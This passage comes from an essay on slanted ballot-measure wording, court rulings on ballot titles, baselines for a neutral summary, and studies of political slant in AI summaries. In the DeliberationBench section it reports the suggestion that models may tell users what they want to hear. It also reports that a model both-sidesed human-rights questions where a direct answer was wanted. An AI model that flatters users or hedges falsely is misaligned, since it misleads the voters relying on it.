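The campaign also objected to the title's "prohibitive framing". Rockwell answered that the campaign was really objecting to the measure itself. But nearly any requirement can be worded as a prohibition. California already checks the signature on each mail ballot envelope before counting the vote, so someone could write that current law prohibits citizens from voting by mail unless they sign the envelope, though few people would call that description impartial.

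The original title was also flawed, because voters reading "additional requirements" wouldn't learn that officials would reject a ballot without the right identification. An even-handed title would include both the requirement and the consequence.

### What the Proposition 39 label left out

The omissions may have been a stronger ground for a challenge than the verb, which got most of the attention. Proposition 39 would have required officials to use their best efforts to verify voters' citizenship and to report each year on the share they verified. The ballot label mentioned neither duty, and the longer summary mentioned only the report. Bonta argued that the report was the only new requirement in that part of the measure, and Rockwell accepted this as a reasonable use of an attorney general's discretion. The campaign didn't press the point at the hearing.

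The voter guide gives some reason to doubt Bonta's account. Its analysis, by the legislature's nonpartisan budget office, describes an existing duty to keep voter rolls up to date, for example by removing people who have died. But it lists checking everyone's citizenship against government data first among the things Proposition 39 would require, not as an existing duty.

Neither the label nor the summary mentioned that the state would have to give a free identification card to any voter who asked for one. This information could matter a great deal to someone who had just read that the measure "prohibits citizens from voting" and was worried about people without a driver's license. The petition mentions the card in its account of the measure but doesn't include the omission among its four grounds for relief. A judge in this kind of case rules on the objections that the parties raise, so the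 judge can uphold a title despite a fault that nobody raised.

Rockwell also treated the earlier title and the budget office's description as irrelevant, because the Elections Code allows the ballot title to differ from other descriptions. The budget office had written that a "Yes" vote would require people to "present additional identifying information" each time they voted, which covers both kinds of voter. The existence of a clearer and equally short alternative is very relevant to whether a summary is slanted, but it doesn't count for much under California law.

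Lucas reports that the campaign appealed, but Democracy Docket's *California Proposition 39 Ballot Language Challenge* (2026), a case log that calls the suit "anti-voting", ends with Rockwell's decision and lists no appeal. The disputed title stayed in the official voter guide.

Voters rejected the measure on November 3 (Lathan, 2026, *California voters reject conservative voter ID proposal*). With 49% of the vote counted, it was losing 60% to 40%, according to a press release from an opponent, the ACLU of Northern California (*California Voters Reject MAGA-backed Proposition 39*, 2026). If that margin held, the ballot title decided the outcome only if it moved about one voter in ten from "Yes" to "No". Effects that large have occurred in survey experiments, but campaigns tend to weaken the influence of official wording, and this measure was heavily contested.

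News coverage can also introduce errors. Proposition 39 would have required voters to identify themselves and officials to check citizenship, but the online description of Lathan's article says it would "require residents to prove their citizenship to vote". A chatbot that relied on a web search could repeat either that error or the official title.

### The gas tax and the attorney general's latitude

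Rockwell relied heavily on a 2017 appeals court ruling about a petition to repeal an increase in California's gas tax, which pays for road repairs. Attorney General Xavier Becerra's title for the petition began "Eliminates recently enacted road repair and transportation funding" and described the taxes and fees it would repeal as "revenues dedicated for those purposes". Kevin Kiley, then a Republican state legislator, complained in CalMatters' *California legislators must stop the attorney general from rigging ballot initiative descriptions* that Becerra had avoided the words "tax" and "fees" in describing the repeal.

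KPBS's *Lawsuit over voter ID initiative language is a California tradition* (2026) describes an earlier case in which a trial judge ordered new wording for a proposed repeal. The appeals court reversed the order, citing the attorney general's latitude under state law. It also read the title together with the longer summary, which it found made confusion unlikely. Voters rejected a similar repeal, Proposition 6, in 2018.

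The petition's effects included both losing a road repair fund and repealing a gas tax. Becerra put the loss first and made the tax hard to recognize. Summary B does something similar with the invented city measure. The appeals court didn't need to find that Becerra's emphasis was the fairest available. Rockwell quotes the court's view that there will always be "a multitude of ways" to describe a measure.

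The same appeals court has also upheld a Republican's wording. In 1996 Attorney General Dan Lungren summarized Proposition 209, which banned racial and gender preferences in public employment, education and contracting, without using the term "affirmative action". A trial judge ordered a change, but the appeals court reversed the order, reasoning that the term can also cover outreach programs that the measure wouldn't ban. Kiley, also a Republican, lists Lungren's summary among the misleading ones.

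Another reversal came in 2010 over Proposition 25, which lowered the share of legislators needed to pass a budget from two-thirds to a simple majority. Its title included the words "Retains Two-Thirds Vote Required for Taxes". A trial judge found the title misleading and ordered those words removed, but the appeals court restored them, Courthouse News reported. The measure passed by 55% to 45%. An accurate statement about what a measure leaves unchanged can still serve mainly as reassurance. This is one of four cases, including the Proposition 5 case in 2024, in which the appeals court reversed a Sacramento trial judge's order to change an attorney general's wording.

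### "Gerrymander" and "restore fairness"

Ohio's Issue 1 of 2024 would have transferred the drawing of electoral districts from politicians to a commission of citizens. The amendment's text banned partisan gerrymandering and required the share of districts that favored each party to be close to that party's share of the statewide vote. The Republican-majority ballot board told voters that the commission would be "required to gerrymander" districts to favor the two largest parties.

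The sponsors objected that the phrase turned the amendment into its opposite. The Supreme Court of Ohio allowed it by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that the word was accurate because the commission would have to draw some districts to favor Republicans and others to favor Democrats. The court ordered the board to correct two of the eight disputed parts, those on court challenges and public comment. Voters rejected Issue 1 that November.

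The ruling depends on a narrow meaning of "gerrymander". Most people use the word for drawing districts that give a party more seats than its votes would justify. A rule that a party with 55% of the vote should be favored in about 55% of the districts is meant to prevent that. Voters who understood "gerrymander" in the usual way would have formed a false belief about the amendment, even though the sentence was true in the court's narrow sense.

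In Virginia, the legislature's Democratic majority wrote a question asking voters whether to "temporarily adopt new congressional districts to restore fairness in the upcoming elections". The new map was expected to change the state's delegation from six Democrats and five Republicans to ten Democrats and one Republican. Republicans sued, and a judge blocked the measure partly because of its wording. The state's supreme court let the vote go ahead, and the measure passed narrowly in April 2026. The court later struck it down because the legislature hadn't followed the required procedure for amending the constitution, Lucas reports, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the question was neutral.

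The text of the measure can't show whether it would "restore fairness", so the phrase isn't really a true statement that misleads. Supporters thought the new map was a fair answer to Republican redistricting in other states, while opponents thought a ten-to-one map was plainly unfair in a competitive state. A phrase like this is easy to spot in an AI summary because a writer can delete it without losing information about what the measure does. The same is true of "strengthen the initiative process" in Utah. "Prohibits" and "gerrymander" are harder to fix because they describe an actual provision, so the writer has to find a replacement.

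### Which slants courts catch

In these seven well-known disputes, the kind of fault in the wording explains the outcome better than the drafter's party does. Courts stepped in when the wording hid a measure's main change or misled voters about its legal effect. They were much more tolerant of wording that described a real effect in hostile or flattering terms. The seven disputes aren't a representative sample, though, and state law also matters. California's courts would probably have been more forgiving than Missouri's of the same sentence.

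Courts sometimes reject loaded words. In 2023 Missouri's appeals court threw out Republican Secretary of State Jay Ashcroft's summaries of several abortion-rights proposals, which warned of "dangerous, unregulated, and unrestricted abortions". But those words were also inaccurate, because the proposals allowed some regulation. Judges are most likely to allow loaded language when they can match it to a provision, as Rockwell did with "prohibits".

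Judges often use a dictionary to decide whether wording is true. Georges used Merriam-Webster to show that "other than" means "except for", and Rockwell used it to show that voting means making a choice. A definition can settle whether a statement is true in some ordinary sense, but it can't show which of several true statements voters needed most. For the same reason, the order of provisions, the choice of examples and the number of words given to each side rarely decide a case.

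### The argument for deference and the reply

The best argument for deference is that most measures have several reasonable descriptions. If judges had to choose the fairest description, they would be doing the drafter's job, and every campaign would have a reason to sue over a version it liked better. Judges can have political views too. California's legislature gave the drafting job to the attorney general, so a court that substitutes its own emphasis is arguably taking a power the law assigned to someone else.

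Courts also have very little time to decide these cases. The Proposition 39 campaign filed its petition on July 28, Rockwell ruled on August 6, and the period for changing the voter guide closed on August 10. In the Proposition 5 case, the California Court of Appeal noted that the state printer needed 55 working days, with its plant running around the clock six days a week. A few days is enough time for a judge to compare a title with a measure, but not for anyone to organize a good study of how voters understand the title. Voters also receive the official guide, which may correct a bad title.

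One objection to this deference is that it makes more sense when the drafter has no stake in the result. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, told KPBS that California invites lawsuits over ballot wording by having a partisan elected official write it. When a measure has several accurate descriptions, an official who wants to influence the vote can pick the most useful one, and deference protects that choice. The voter guide helps only people who read it, and few participants in Burnett's survey experiment opened the full text even when it was one click away.

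Judges could ask more of drafters while keeping most of their deference. If a title leaves out something important and has words to spare, a court could require the official to explain the omission. Bonta would then have had to explain why he left the free card and the citizenship checks out of a label with 14 unused words. Challengers could also bring better evidence. The Proposition 5 challenge failed partly because nobody had shown the court that voters would be misled. A simple comparison of what people believed after reading two versions might have shown that.

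Few of the arguments for judicial deference apply to a chatbot. No legislature has given its developer the job of describing measures to voters, and the developer can correct an answer without reprinting anything. So a company shouldn't treat wording as good enough for an AI summary just because a court would allow an attorney general to use it.

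## What a neutral summary would be

An auditor of AI summaries has no court's standard to rely on, so the auditor needs a baseline, which is a description of the neutral summary to compare the real one with. Four baselines are plausible, and the invented city measure shows how they differ.

| Baseline | Rule | Applied to the city measure |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion | Each part of the measure gets the same share of the summary as it has of the text | If the six provisions are equally long, each gets a sixth of the words |
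| Equal space | Each side's case gets the same room | "Supporters say the money would pay for shelter beds and cleaner streets. Opponents say shoppers would pay more while large businesses would pay less." |
| Legal change | The summary gives current law and the law if the measure passes, without argument | It might begin, "The sales tax would rise from 8.0% to 8.5% for ten years. A levy on large businesses that brings in $15 million a year would end." |
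| Informed reader | Readers end up believing and choosing what they would if they were fully informed | No fixed wording, since it depends on how readers respond |

On many short measures, summaries written to these rules would look much alike. Harder measures pull them apart.

### One decisive clause in a long text

In 2015, Ohioans voted on Issue 3, a constitutional amendment to legalize marijuana. The text was more than 11 single-spaced pages long, according to the Supreme Court of Ohio's *State ex rel. ResponsibleOhio v. Ohio Ballot Bd* (2015). It covered medical use, licensed home growing, possession of up to an ounce, taxes and a new regulator. One subsection allowed growing facilities at ten designated locations. After four years, the state could allow another facility, but only if the existing ones couldn't meet demand.

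A 100-word summary with equal space for each page of that text would have about nine words per page. If the rule on growing sites filled half a page, it would get four or five words, which is enough for "allows ten designated growing sites" but not enough to add that other commercial growers would be shut out.

Secretary of State Jon Husted, who opposed the measure, opened its title with the clause. As Vote Smart lists it, the title began "Grants a Monopoly for the Commercial Production and Sale of Marijuana". Husted said there was no better way to describe the plan, The Columbus Dispatch (2015) reported. The court ordered corrections to four paragraphs of the ballot language but left "monopoly" in the title, according to the Associated Press (2015). Voters rejected the measure.

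Giving each clause space in proportion to its length works badly because that length reflects how much legal detail the clause needs, which has little to do with how much voters care about it. Sponsors could also exploit the rule by writing long, popular sections around a short, unpopular one. And the rule gives no space to effects that the text doesn't mention, such as the capital gains tax cut in *Finfer*.

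Even measuring how much of a measure concerns each subject is open to dispute. Ohio's 2023 abortion amendment listed five kinds of reproductive decision, including contraception and miscarriage care, but the ballot language named only abortion. In the Supreme Court of Ohio's *State ex rel. Ohioans United for Reprod. Rights v. Ohio Ballot Bd* (2023), the lead opinion found the omission immaterial, partly because most of the amendment's detail concerned abortion. That reasoning fits a count of words, but if each listed decision counted equally, abortion would get a fifth of the space.

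Giving both sides equal space would have brought up the growing sites, because opponents of Issue 3 campaigned against the monopoly. It would help less with a measure that had no organized opposition, such as California's Proposition 58, because perhaps nobody pointed out the awkward clause. A summary based on legal change would include the ten sites, but that standard doesn't determine how prominent they should be. Allowing adults to possess marijuana is also a large legal change, arguably a larger one.

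The informed-reader baseline handles this case best. Under this baseline, the clause belongs in the summary if knowing about it would change many voters' minds, and near the top if it would change more minds than anything else. But it is hard to find out how many voters would change their minds.

### One side with weak arguments

Equal space is most attractive when people disagree about values. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested a related idea, that a neutral answer is one that both sides approve of as much as possible and to the same degree. Among the answers that nobody could make more popular with one side without losing approval from the other, the neutral one has the smallest gap between the two sides' average approval. Without the first condition, an answer that everyone hated equally would count as neutral.

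Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues. Answers that gave each side one short paragraph scored 0.68 out of 1 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. They came closest to the ideal on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, they lost less than 10% of the approval that a one-sided answer got from the people it agreed with. The loss was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion. The researchers attributed the largest drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all.

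This is good evidence that partisans will accept an even-handed answer. But approval is a poor test of a ballot summary, because readers can't object to an omission they don't know about. Stray and colleagues also deliberately chose questions about values, so their results don't cover disputes in which one side has its facts wrong.

Suppose the main argument against the city measure is that it will tax groceries, which is false because the text exempts them. A writer who wants to give both sides equal space can repeat the claim uncorrected, or correct it and so use the opponents' space to rebut them. The writer could also substitute a better argument, such as the loss of the business levy, but the opponents haven't made that argument.

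*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that auditors measure both coverage and validity against a reference set of views that people hold or regard as defensible. Coverage is the share of that set that an answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's views that belong to the set. If the set has six views and a summary presents four, three of which are in the set, coverage is 3/6 = 0.5 and validity is 3/4 = 0.75. An invented argument lowers validity, but a popular falsehood doesn't if enough people believe it to put it in the set. The paper warns that the result depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible.

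An issue may also have more than two sides. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found six distinct views on gun control among its participants. In the paper's example, an answer that reflects two of those views, held by 61% and 5% of people, covers a third of the views but represents about two-thirds of the people. The paper also found that models that covered more views tended to be judged more politically slanted by people in another study (a correlation of −0.41). With only seven models, this could easily be chance, but it suggests that including more views may not make an answer look more neutral.

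The legal-change baseline leaves arguments out, so weak arguments don't affect it. The summary would say that groceries would be exempt. Under the informed-reader baseline, a widespread false belief would be a reason to mention the exemption earlier, so the neutral wording could change during a campaign as voters' misconceptions changed.

### A word that is itself the dispute

Describing a legal change without argument requires words that both sides accept, and sometimes there aren't any. WOUB, an Ohio public broadcaster, reported that the 2023 Ohio amendment used "fetus" once, while the ballot language used "unborn child" four times. The sponsors objected that "unborn child" carried a moral judgment. The Supreme Court of Ohio allowed the term because the sponsors hadn't argued that it was inaccurate, and accurate wording about something in the amendment doesn't count as argument. But two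 names for the same thing can both be accurate, so accuracy isn't enough to choose between them.

Copying the measure's own term isn't neutral either, because its sponsors chose it. In this case a writer could avoid both words: "The state could generally ban abortion only after viability, and not when the patient's doctor judges it necessary to protect the patient's life or health." Viability is the point at which survival outside the uterus becomes likely.

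"Tax" and "fee" are harder to avoid. A summary could truthfully say "Drivers would pay $50 a year for road repairs" and use neither word. But some voters oppose every new tax and would want to know whether this is one, and Kevin Kiley complained about this kind of avoidance in the California gas tax title. If the law classes the charge as a tax, the summary should use the word. If the classification is disputed, the summary should say so, even if that takes a dozen words.

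Barber and colleagues found that stating current law can also affect votes. Omitting current law was an issue in another Ohio case, from 2023, over a proposal to make the state constitution harder to amend. The ballot description didn't compare the new rules with the existing ones, including a 10-day period for fixing petitions that the proposal would have abolished. The League of Women Voters of Ohio argued that this was deceptive, according to the League of Women Voters' *One Person One Vote v. Ohio Ballot Board*.

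Leaving out current law seems the worse fault. A vote on a measure is a choice between current law and the law as the measure would change it, so voters need to know both. If they then prefer what they're used to, they haven't misunderstood anything.

For someone who asks what a measure does, legal change is the best baseline, because most disputes about it can be settled by checking the law. The summary still needs the informed-reader baseline to decide what comes first. For someone who asks for the arguments, it is better to give each side equal space and correct false claims. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI answers in general. It draws on interviews with senior experts, who settled on a flowchart that sorts requests by type and applies different editorial rules to each. The flowchart ends in a yes-or-no verdict of "approximate neutrality", which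 the paper doesn't claim is the only or best definition. *NewsBench* (2026) also uses named editorial rules. When an answer fails them, the benchmark determines which way it leans, partly from what it omits and whether it holds one side to a higher standard of proof.

### The argument that no summary can be neutral

If every baseline has hard cases, perhaps neutrality is the wrong thing to look for. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI system can be completely neutral. A moderate answer is itself a political position, they point out, and staying silent tends to favor whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality also rests on values, such as tolerance, that not everyone shares. For summaries, a simpler argument leads to the same conclusion:

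1. Every summary selects.
2. Selection needs a standard of importance.
3. Such standards are contested.
4. So no summary is neutral.

The first premise holds for most measures, but a few are short enough to print in full instead of summarizing. The sponsors of Ohio's 2023 amendment asked the ballot board to print the full text, and Justice Brunner, who dissented in part, noted that the board's version contained more words than the amendment. Few voters would read the 11 pages of Issue 3 in a voting booth. The full text can also leave out an important effect, as the Massachusetts tax initiative did.

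One way around the second premise would be a lottery, in which a computer picks provisions at random and nobody judges which ones matter. There are 20 ways to choose three of the city measure's six provisions. One gives the contents of Summary A and another gives those of Summary B. If every voter got a fresh draw, the lottery would favor neither side on average, but one voter in ten would receive one of those two lopsided summaries. Fisher and colleagues make the same point about language models, which can be neutral on average but biased in a particular answer. The lottery also still applies a standard, and not a very good one, because it treats all provisions as equally important.

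The third premise is the weakest. People disagree about what is important even where politics plays no part. For *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), 18 experts rated how important it was for a summary to answer various questions about documents in their field. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average correlation between raters was 0.60 for meeting transcripts, 0.46 for medical trials and only 0.16 for discussions of astrophysics results. The researchers suggest that the first two have established conventions about what a summary should contain. Each field had only three to five raters, so the figures are rough. Ballot summaries could also develop conventions, such as always giving the cost and the current law, and people might then disagree less.

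Models can't be relied on to set the standard for a neutral summary. In the same study, their choices of what to include were very consistent between runs but matched the experts' ratings only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.24. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had language models rate encyclopedia articles for neutrality, using an eight-part definition. When the researchers removed the definition, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. The models evidently already had a similar idea of neutrality, but models that learned from similar text could share blind spots.

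People who disagree about the importance of lesser details may still agree on the main points. *Not Worth Mentioning?* (2026) describes a long-standing method for handling unstable judgments, which is to collect several people's summaries and give priority to the points that recur. If each campaign had to write a full and honest summary of the city measure, both would surely include the sales tax increase, though they might disagree about whether to mention the oversight committee. The method could still miss a fact that both campaigns find embarrassing.

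The conclusion is also weaker than it seems. At most, the premises show that no summary is perfectly neutral by everyone's standard, which doesn't make all summaries equally slanted. The earlier 24-word simplification, unlike Summary A, mentions the tax increase. Each covers three of the six provisions, so they are about equal on proportion, but the simplification is better on equal space and legal change, and very likely better for an informed reader. An auditor can therefore judge it the more neutral of the two without deciding which baseline is right. When the baselines rank two summaries differently, the verdict depends on which baseline the auditor chose, and the auditor should disclose that choice.

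### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues accept this reply. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to get closer to it. The first four in the table apply to a single answer, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all the AI systems that people can choose from.

| Technique | What it would mean for a ballot measure | Main cost |
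|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to summarize the measure | The voter learns nothing |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts without answering the question | The voter may be confused or frustrated |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Long answers, and disputes over what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | The bias can still influence the voter |
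| Uniform neutrality | It answers everyone in the same way | No tailoring to a voter's needs |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the voter's own politics | It reinforces what the voter already thinks |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | People who know about a bias can still be swayed by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Voters choose among models with different leanings | Contradictory answers and too much to read |

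Several of these would help little with the city measure. Fisher and colleagues write uniform neutrality as *M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*), meaning that model *M* gives about the same answer to question *x* whether it has user data *K* or *L*. A chatbot that gave Summary A to every voter in the city would satisfy this definition. Reflective neutrality could mean giving Summary A to likely supporters and Summary B to likely opponents, which is closer to a campaign's targeted advertising than to neutrality. Refusal avoids a slanted answer, but it leaves voters to rely on the official title or the campaigns. Reasonable pluralism is the most useful of the eight for someone who wants the arguments.

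The researchers also tested which techniques models used on 3,000 prompts about political opinions. GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% and Llama-3.3 in 8%. GPT-4o labeled the answers, including its own, and its labels matched human checkers' labels on 75% of a small sample. The labels recorded only whether an answer gave several views, not whether it treated them fairly.

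Pluralism can go too far. Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered a range of views 68.8% of the time when the researchers asked about rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where they wanted a direct answer. Fisher and colleagues warn of "both-sidesism", in which a model presents less credible views as equally valid. All of these models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

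People seem able to tell when one answer is more neutral than another. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) reproduces an abstract by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, who found that users saw models' answers as more neutral when the models were told to take a neutral stance.

### DeliberationBench

Using the informed-reader baseline requires finding out what informed people would think. One possibility is a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them vetted and balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts with opposing views. Then they repeat the survey.

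*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four such polls, held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, to judge how AI models influence people. The polls covered 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and the behavior of chatbots. Several resembled ballot measures, such as proposals to require voters to show photo identification and to tax capital gains like wages.

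The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and asked for their views on a set of these proposals. Three-quarters then discussed the topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest, the control group, talked to a model about travel. Nobody told the models to argue for a side. Discussions lasted about ten minutes on average, and then participants gave their views again.

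About 44% of those who discussed the issues said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the AI questions. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. This link was statistically significant for the political questions (*p* = 0.02) and the AI questions (*p* = 0.01), and the control group showed no sign of it. The six models had very similar effects.

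Talking to the models didn't have all the effects of deliberation. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the AI conversations (+0.03). People's answers became less spread out in the polls but slightly more spread out after talking to a model, though the difference from the control group could be chance (*p* = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that models may be more likely than a stranger with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear.

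A correlation is also a fairly weak test. It shows whether the changes followed the same pattern across proposals, but adding the same amount to every change wouldn't affect it. A model that nudged people toward "Yes" on every proposal could therefore score as well as one that didn't. A good result across dozens of proposals also doesn't show that the model treated any particular one neutrally. Participants could question the model and push back, which a person reading a summary can't do.

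### Informed opinion as the standard

Informed opinion is attractive as a test mainly because people who disagree about a measure can agree on it in advance. Both sides need only accept that people should learn about the measure and hear from each side before they decide, whether support then rises or falls. The test could also help with measures such as Proposition 58, where support was far higher under the official label than under a description of the repeal. A group given the full measure, good briefings and a weekend to think could show the level of informed support, which might fall between those two results or outside them.

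But whoever writes the briefings must select facts, rank them and choose between "fetus" and "unborn child", which raises the same problem of neutrality. Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can make those choices from a "view from nowhere". The problem is smaller for a long briefing, because it can hold far more than a 100-word summary and advocates from both sides can check it. People in a discussion group may also change their minds because of who else is in the room.

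A summary can lead to the result informed voters would choose without being neutral. If informed voters would reject a measure, a summary consisting only of the words "Vote No" might produce the same result. Errors can also cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 informed voters would support the city measure, but a summary misleads ten of them into opposing it and ten opponents into supporting it. Support is still 60%, even though the summary misled 20 people.

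Deliberative polls also have serious practical limits. They take time and money, so organizers could hardly run one for every measure on a long ballot. Their results also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other subjects, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. They also warn developers against training models to match the polls, since a model might sometimes inform people better than a poll did, and the mismatch would then not be a fault in the model.

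It is safer to judge a summary by whether it leaves readers with informed beliefs than by whether it leads them to informed choices. An auditor could check what readers of an Issue 3 summary believed about the growing sites without knowing how a fully informed Ohioan would have voted.

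## How much slant has been found in AI summaries

Most research on slant in AI summaries scores the text itself and doesn't check what readers believe afterwards. The summaries studied were usually of news articles, interviews or parliamentary debates. The results seem to conflict. Some studies found a lean to the left, others found a drift to the center, and one study of search engines found that far-right parties got too much attention.

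### Five routes

Slant can enter a summary by at least five routes when nobody has asked for it. The examples below use the invented city measure.

| Route | How it could affect the city measure | Have researchers tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the source | The repeal of the business levy comes last and drops out | Yes, in debates, interviews and product reviews |
| Choice of web pages | A search finds mostly opponents' websites | Partly: they have counted what search results mention |
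| Copying a slanted source | The chatbot repeats an official title that omits the tax | Yes for news articles, but not for ballot titles |
| Training | The model treats a sales tax as bigger news than shelter beds | Partly: they can see a lean but seldom trace it to the training |
| The user's wording | Someone asks, "Why is the city raising taxes again?" | Yes for open requests to take a side, but hardly at all for loaded questions |

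Slant can enter a single answer in several ways. If a voter asks about a proposition by number, for example, the search engine picks the pages, one of them may contain the attorney general's title, and the model may open its answer with that title because it came first.

### Who gets left out of a debate

The most detailed evidence on position comes from *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025). It covers 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups. Five models summarized the debates: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Each model used four methods on both the multilingual transcript and the official English translation, for a total of 2,000 summaries.

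To measure how well a summary covered a speaker, the researchers had another model reconstruct the speaker's contribution from the summary alone. They then compared the reconstruction with the original speech using BERTScore, which measures how closely two texts match in meaning. A speaker left out of the summary scores about 0, and a speaker whose views are attributed to someone else also loses points. Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and found 96% of them accurate.

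When the models summarized a whole debate in one step, the Claude models did best by the early speakers. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored the last ones and ignored many in the middle entirely. The published regression shows how large the effect was:

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>*x* + β<sub>2</sub>*x*²

Here *s* is the speaker's score, and *x* runs from 0 for the first speaker to 1 for the last. For Claude Sonnet 4 the three coefficients are −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311. For a speaker halfway through the debate, the formula gives −0.174 − 2.205 + 0.828 = −1.551, which converts to a score of 0.17. The first speaker scores 0.46 and the last 0.22. For GPT-5 the scores are 0.50 at the start, 0.42 in the middle and 0.40 at the end, so the newest and largest models may have much less of this problem.

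Language also had an effect, though a smaller one than speaking order. Speakers of languages with less text online, measured by the number of Wikipedia articles, fared worse in the summaries than English speakers, even when the model read the official English translation. This is perhaps because the translation had already lost some of the original.

Both Claude models covered speakers from left-of-center parties more fully than others. So did Phi-4 with a method that reduced the effect of speaking order. This is slant by omission, because the summaries included more of some parties' speeches than others' but reported what they included with nearly equal accuracy. But the comparison controlled only for when people spoke. Left-of-center speakers may have given speeches that were easier to summarize, for example by making more concrete proposals.

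Summaries of shorter texts show a weaker preference for the beginning of the source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found this preference in 10.12% of summaries. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), describes the method. The researchers split each source into thirds and counted a summary as favoring the beginning if its similarity score was at least 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle third. Writers often put the main point first, so some of these summaries may have been right to favor the beginning.

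The risk probably grows with a ballot measure's length. A model with this weakness is unlikely to omit a provision of the city measure, which fits in a paragraph, but it could miss a decisive clause in the middle of a measure as long as Ohio's 11-page marijuana amendment. Earlier research reviewed in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that some models also rely more on the start of a text when the summary has to be very short.

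Order could also matter when a chatbot reads several pages that disagree. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash passages about parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. GPT and Qwen often favored the first of two contradictory passages in the German data, but not in the Dutch. The first German passage also tended to give the party's real position, so the models may have favored it because it matched their training data.

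### What a search brings up

A chatbot that searches the web depends on the pages it finds. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) examined search results from just before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. Automated browsers in five European countries and 15 American counties typed neutral queries, such as "european parliament parties", into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. The researchers counted the parties, politicians and issues in the headlines and web addresses on 4,358 pages of results.

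In Europe, the radical right's share of Google's political mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls and 17 points above its share of media coverage. In the United States, the two parties got similar attention. But for queries about issues, 83% of Google's results concerned topics that matter more to Republican voters, or 62% excluding the economy. The other search engines were more balanced on issues.

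Damião and colleagues put longer questions to ChatGPT, which had no web access in this test, and to Microsoft's Copilot, which did. ChatGPT named the radical right more often than expected from the polls, though no more than the media did. It also gave the Greens more attention than most of the benchmarks would justify. Copilot's choice of American issues closely resembled that of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Copilot may have passed on what Bing selected, but the researchers didn't trace any answer back to its sources. They also had few chatbot answers, 205 by one count in the paper and 174 by another.

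The study counted headlines attacking a party the same as headlines praising it. It therefore better supports the claim that neutral questions can bring up a lopsided set of pages than the claim that those pages help the party they mention. A similar count for a ballot measure would need to separate campaign websites, news stories and official guides.

### Slant that the source already had

News articles offer the best test of whether models copy a slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested the summary features of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet as an ordinary user would encounter them. In February and March 2026, the study ran 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets through all three browsers, producing 41,331 summaries. GPT-5.2 rated every article and summary on a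 scale from very left to very right.

The browsers seldom added a slant, giving neutral articles neutral summaries 94.7% of the time. They left the slant in place in about seven out of ten slanted articles, producing a more neutral summary for 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones.

The summaries toned down 41.2% of articles favorable to Republicans but only 22.6% of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the rates were nearly equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. After reading some of the texts, Xia and colleagues suggested that journalists may simply express these attitudes in different ways, some of which are more likely to be kept when an article is shortened.

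The judge's mistakes probably make the browsers look a little better than they are. Its ratings of ideological lean matched human ratings 80% of the time on a sample of 25 articles and their summaries. Some articles it rated as slanted must have been neutral, and a neutral summary of one would look like an improvement even though the browser had removed no slant.

Models are probably more likely to copy an official ballot title than a news article, since the title is short and carries the state's authority. California's Proposition 39 would make a good test. A researcher could give a model the text of the measure alone, then add the title, which begins "Prohibits citizens from voting", and see how often those words or that emphasis appear in the summary. If models handle titles as the browsers handled articles, most of the title's slant would carry over into the summary.

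### Framing that the source didn't have

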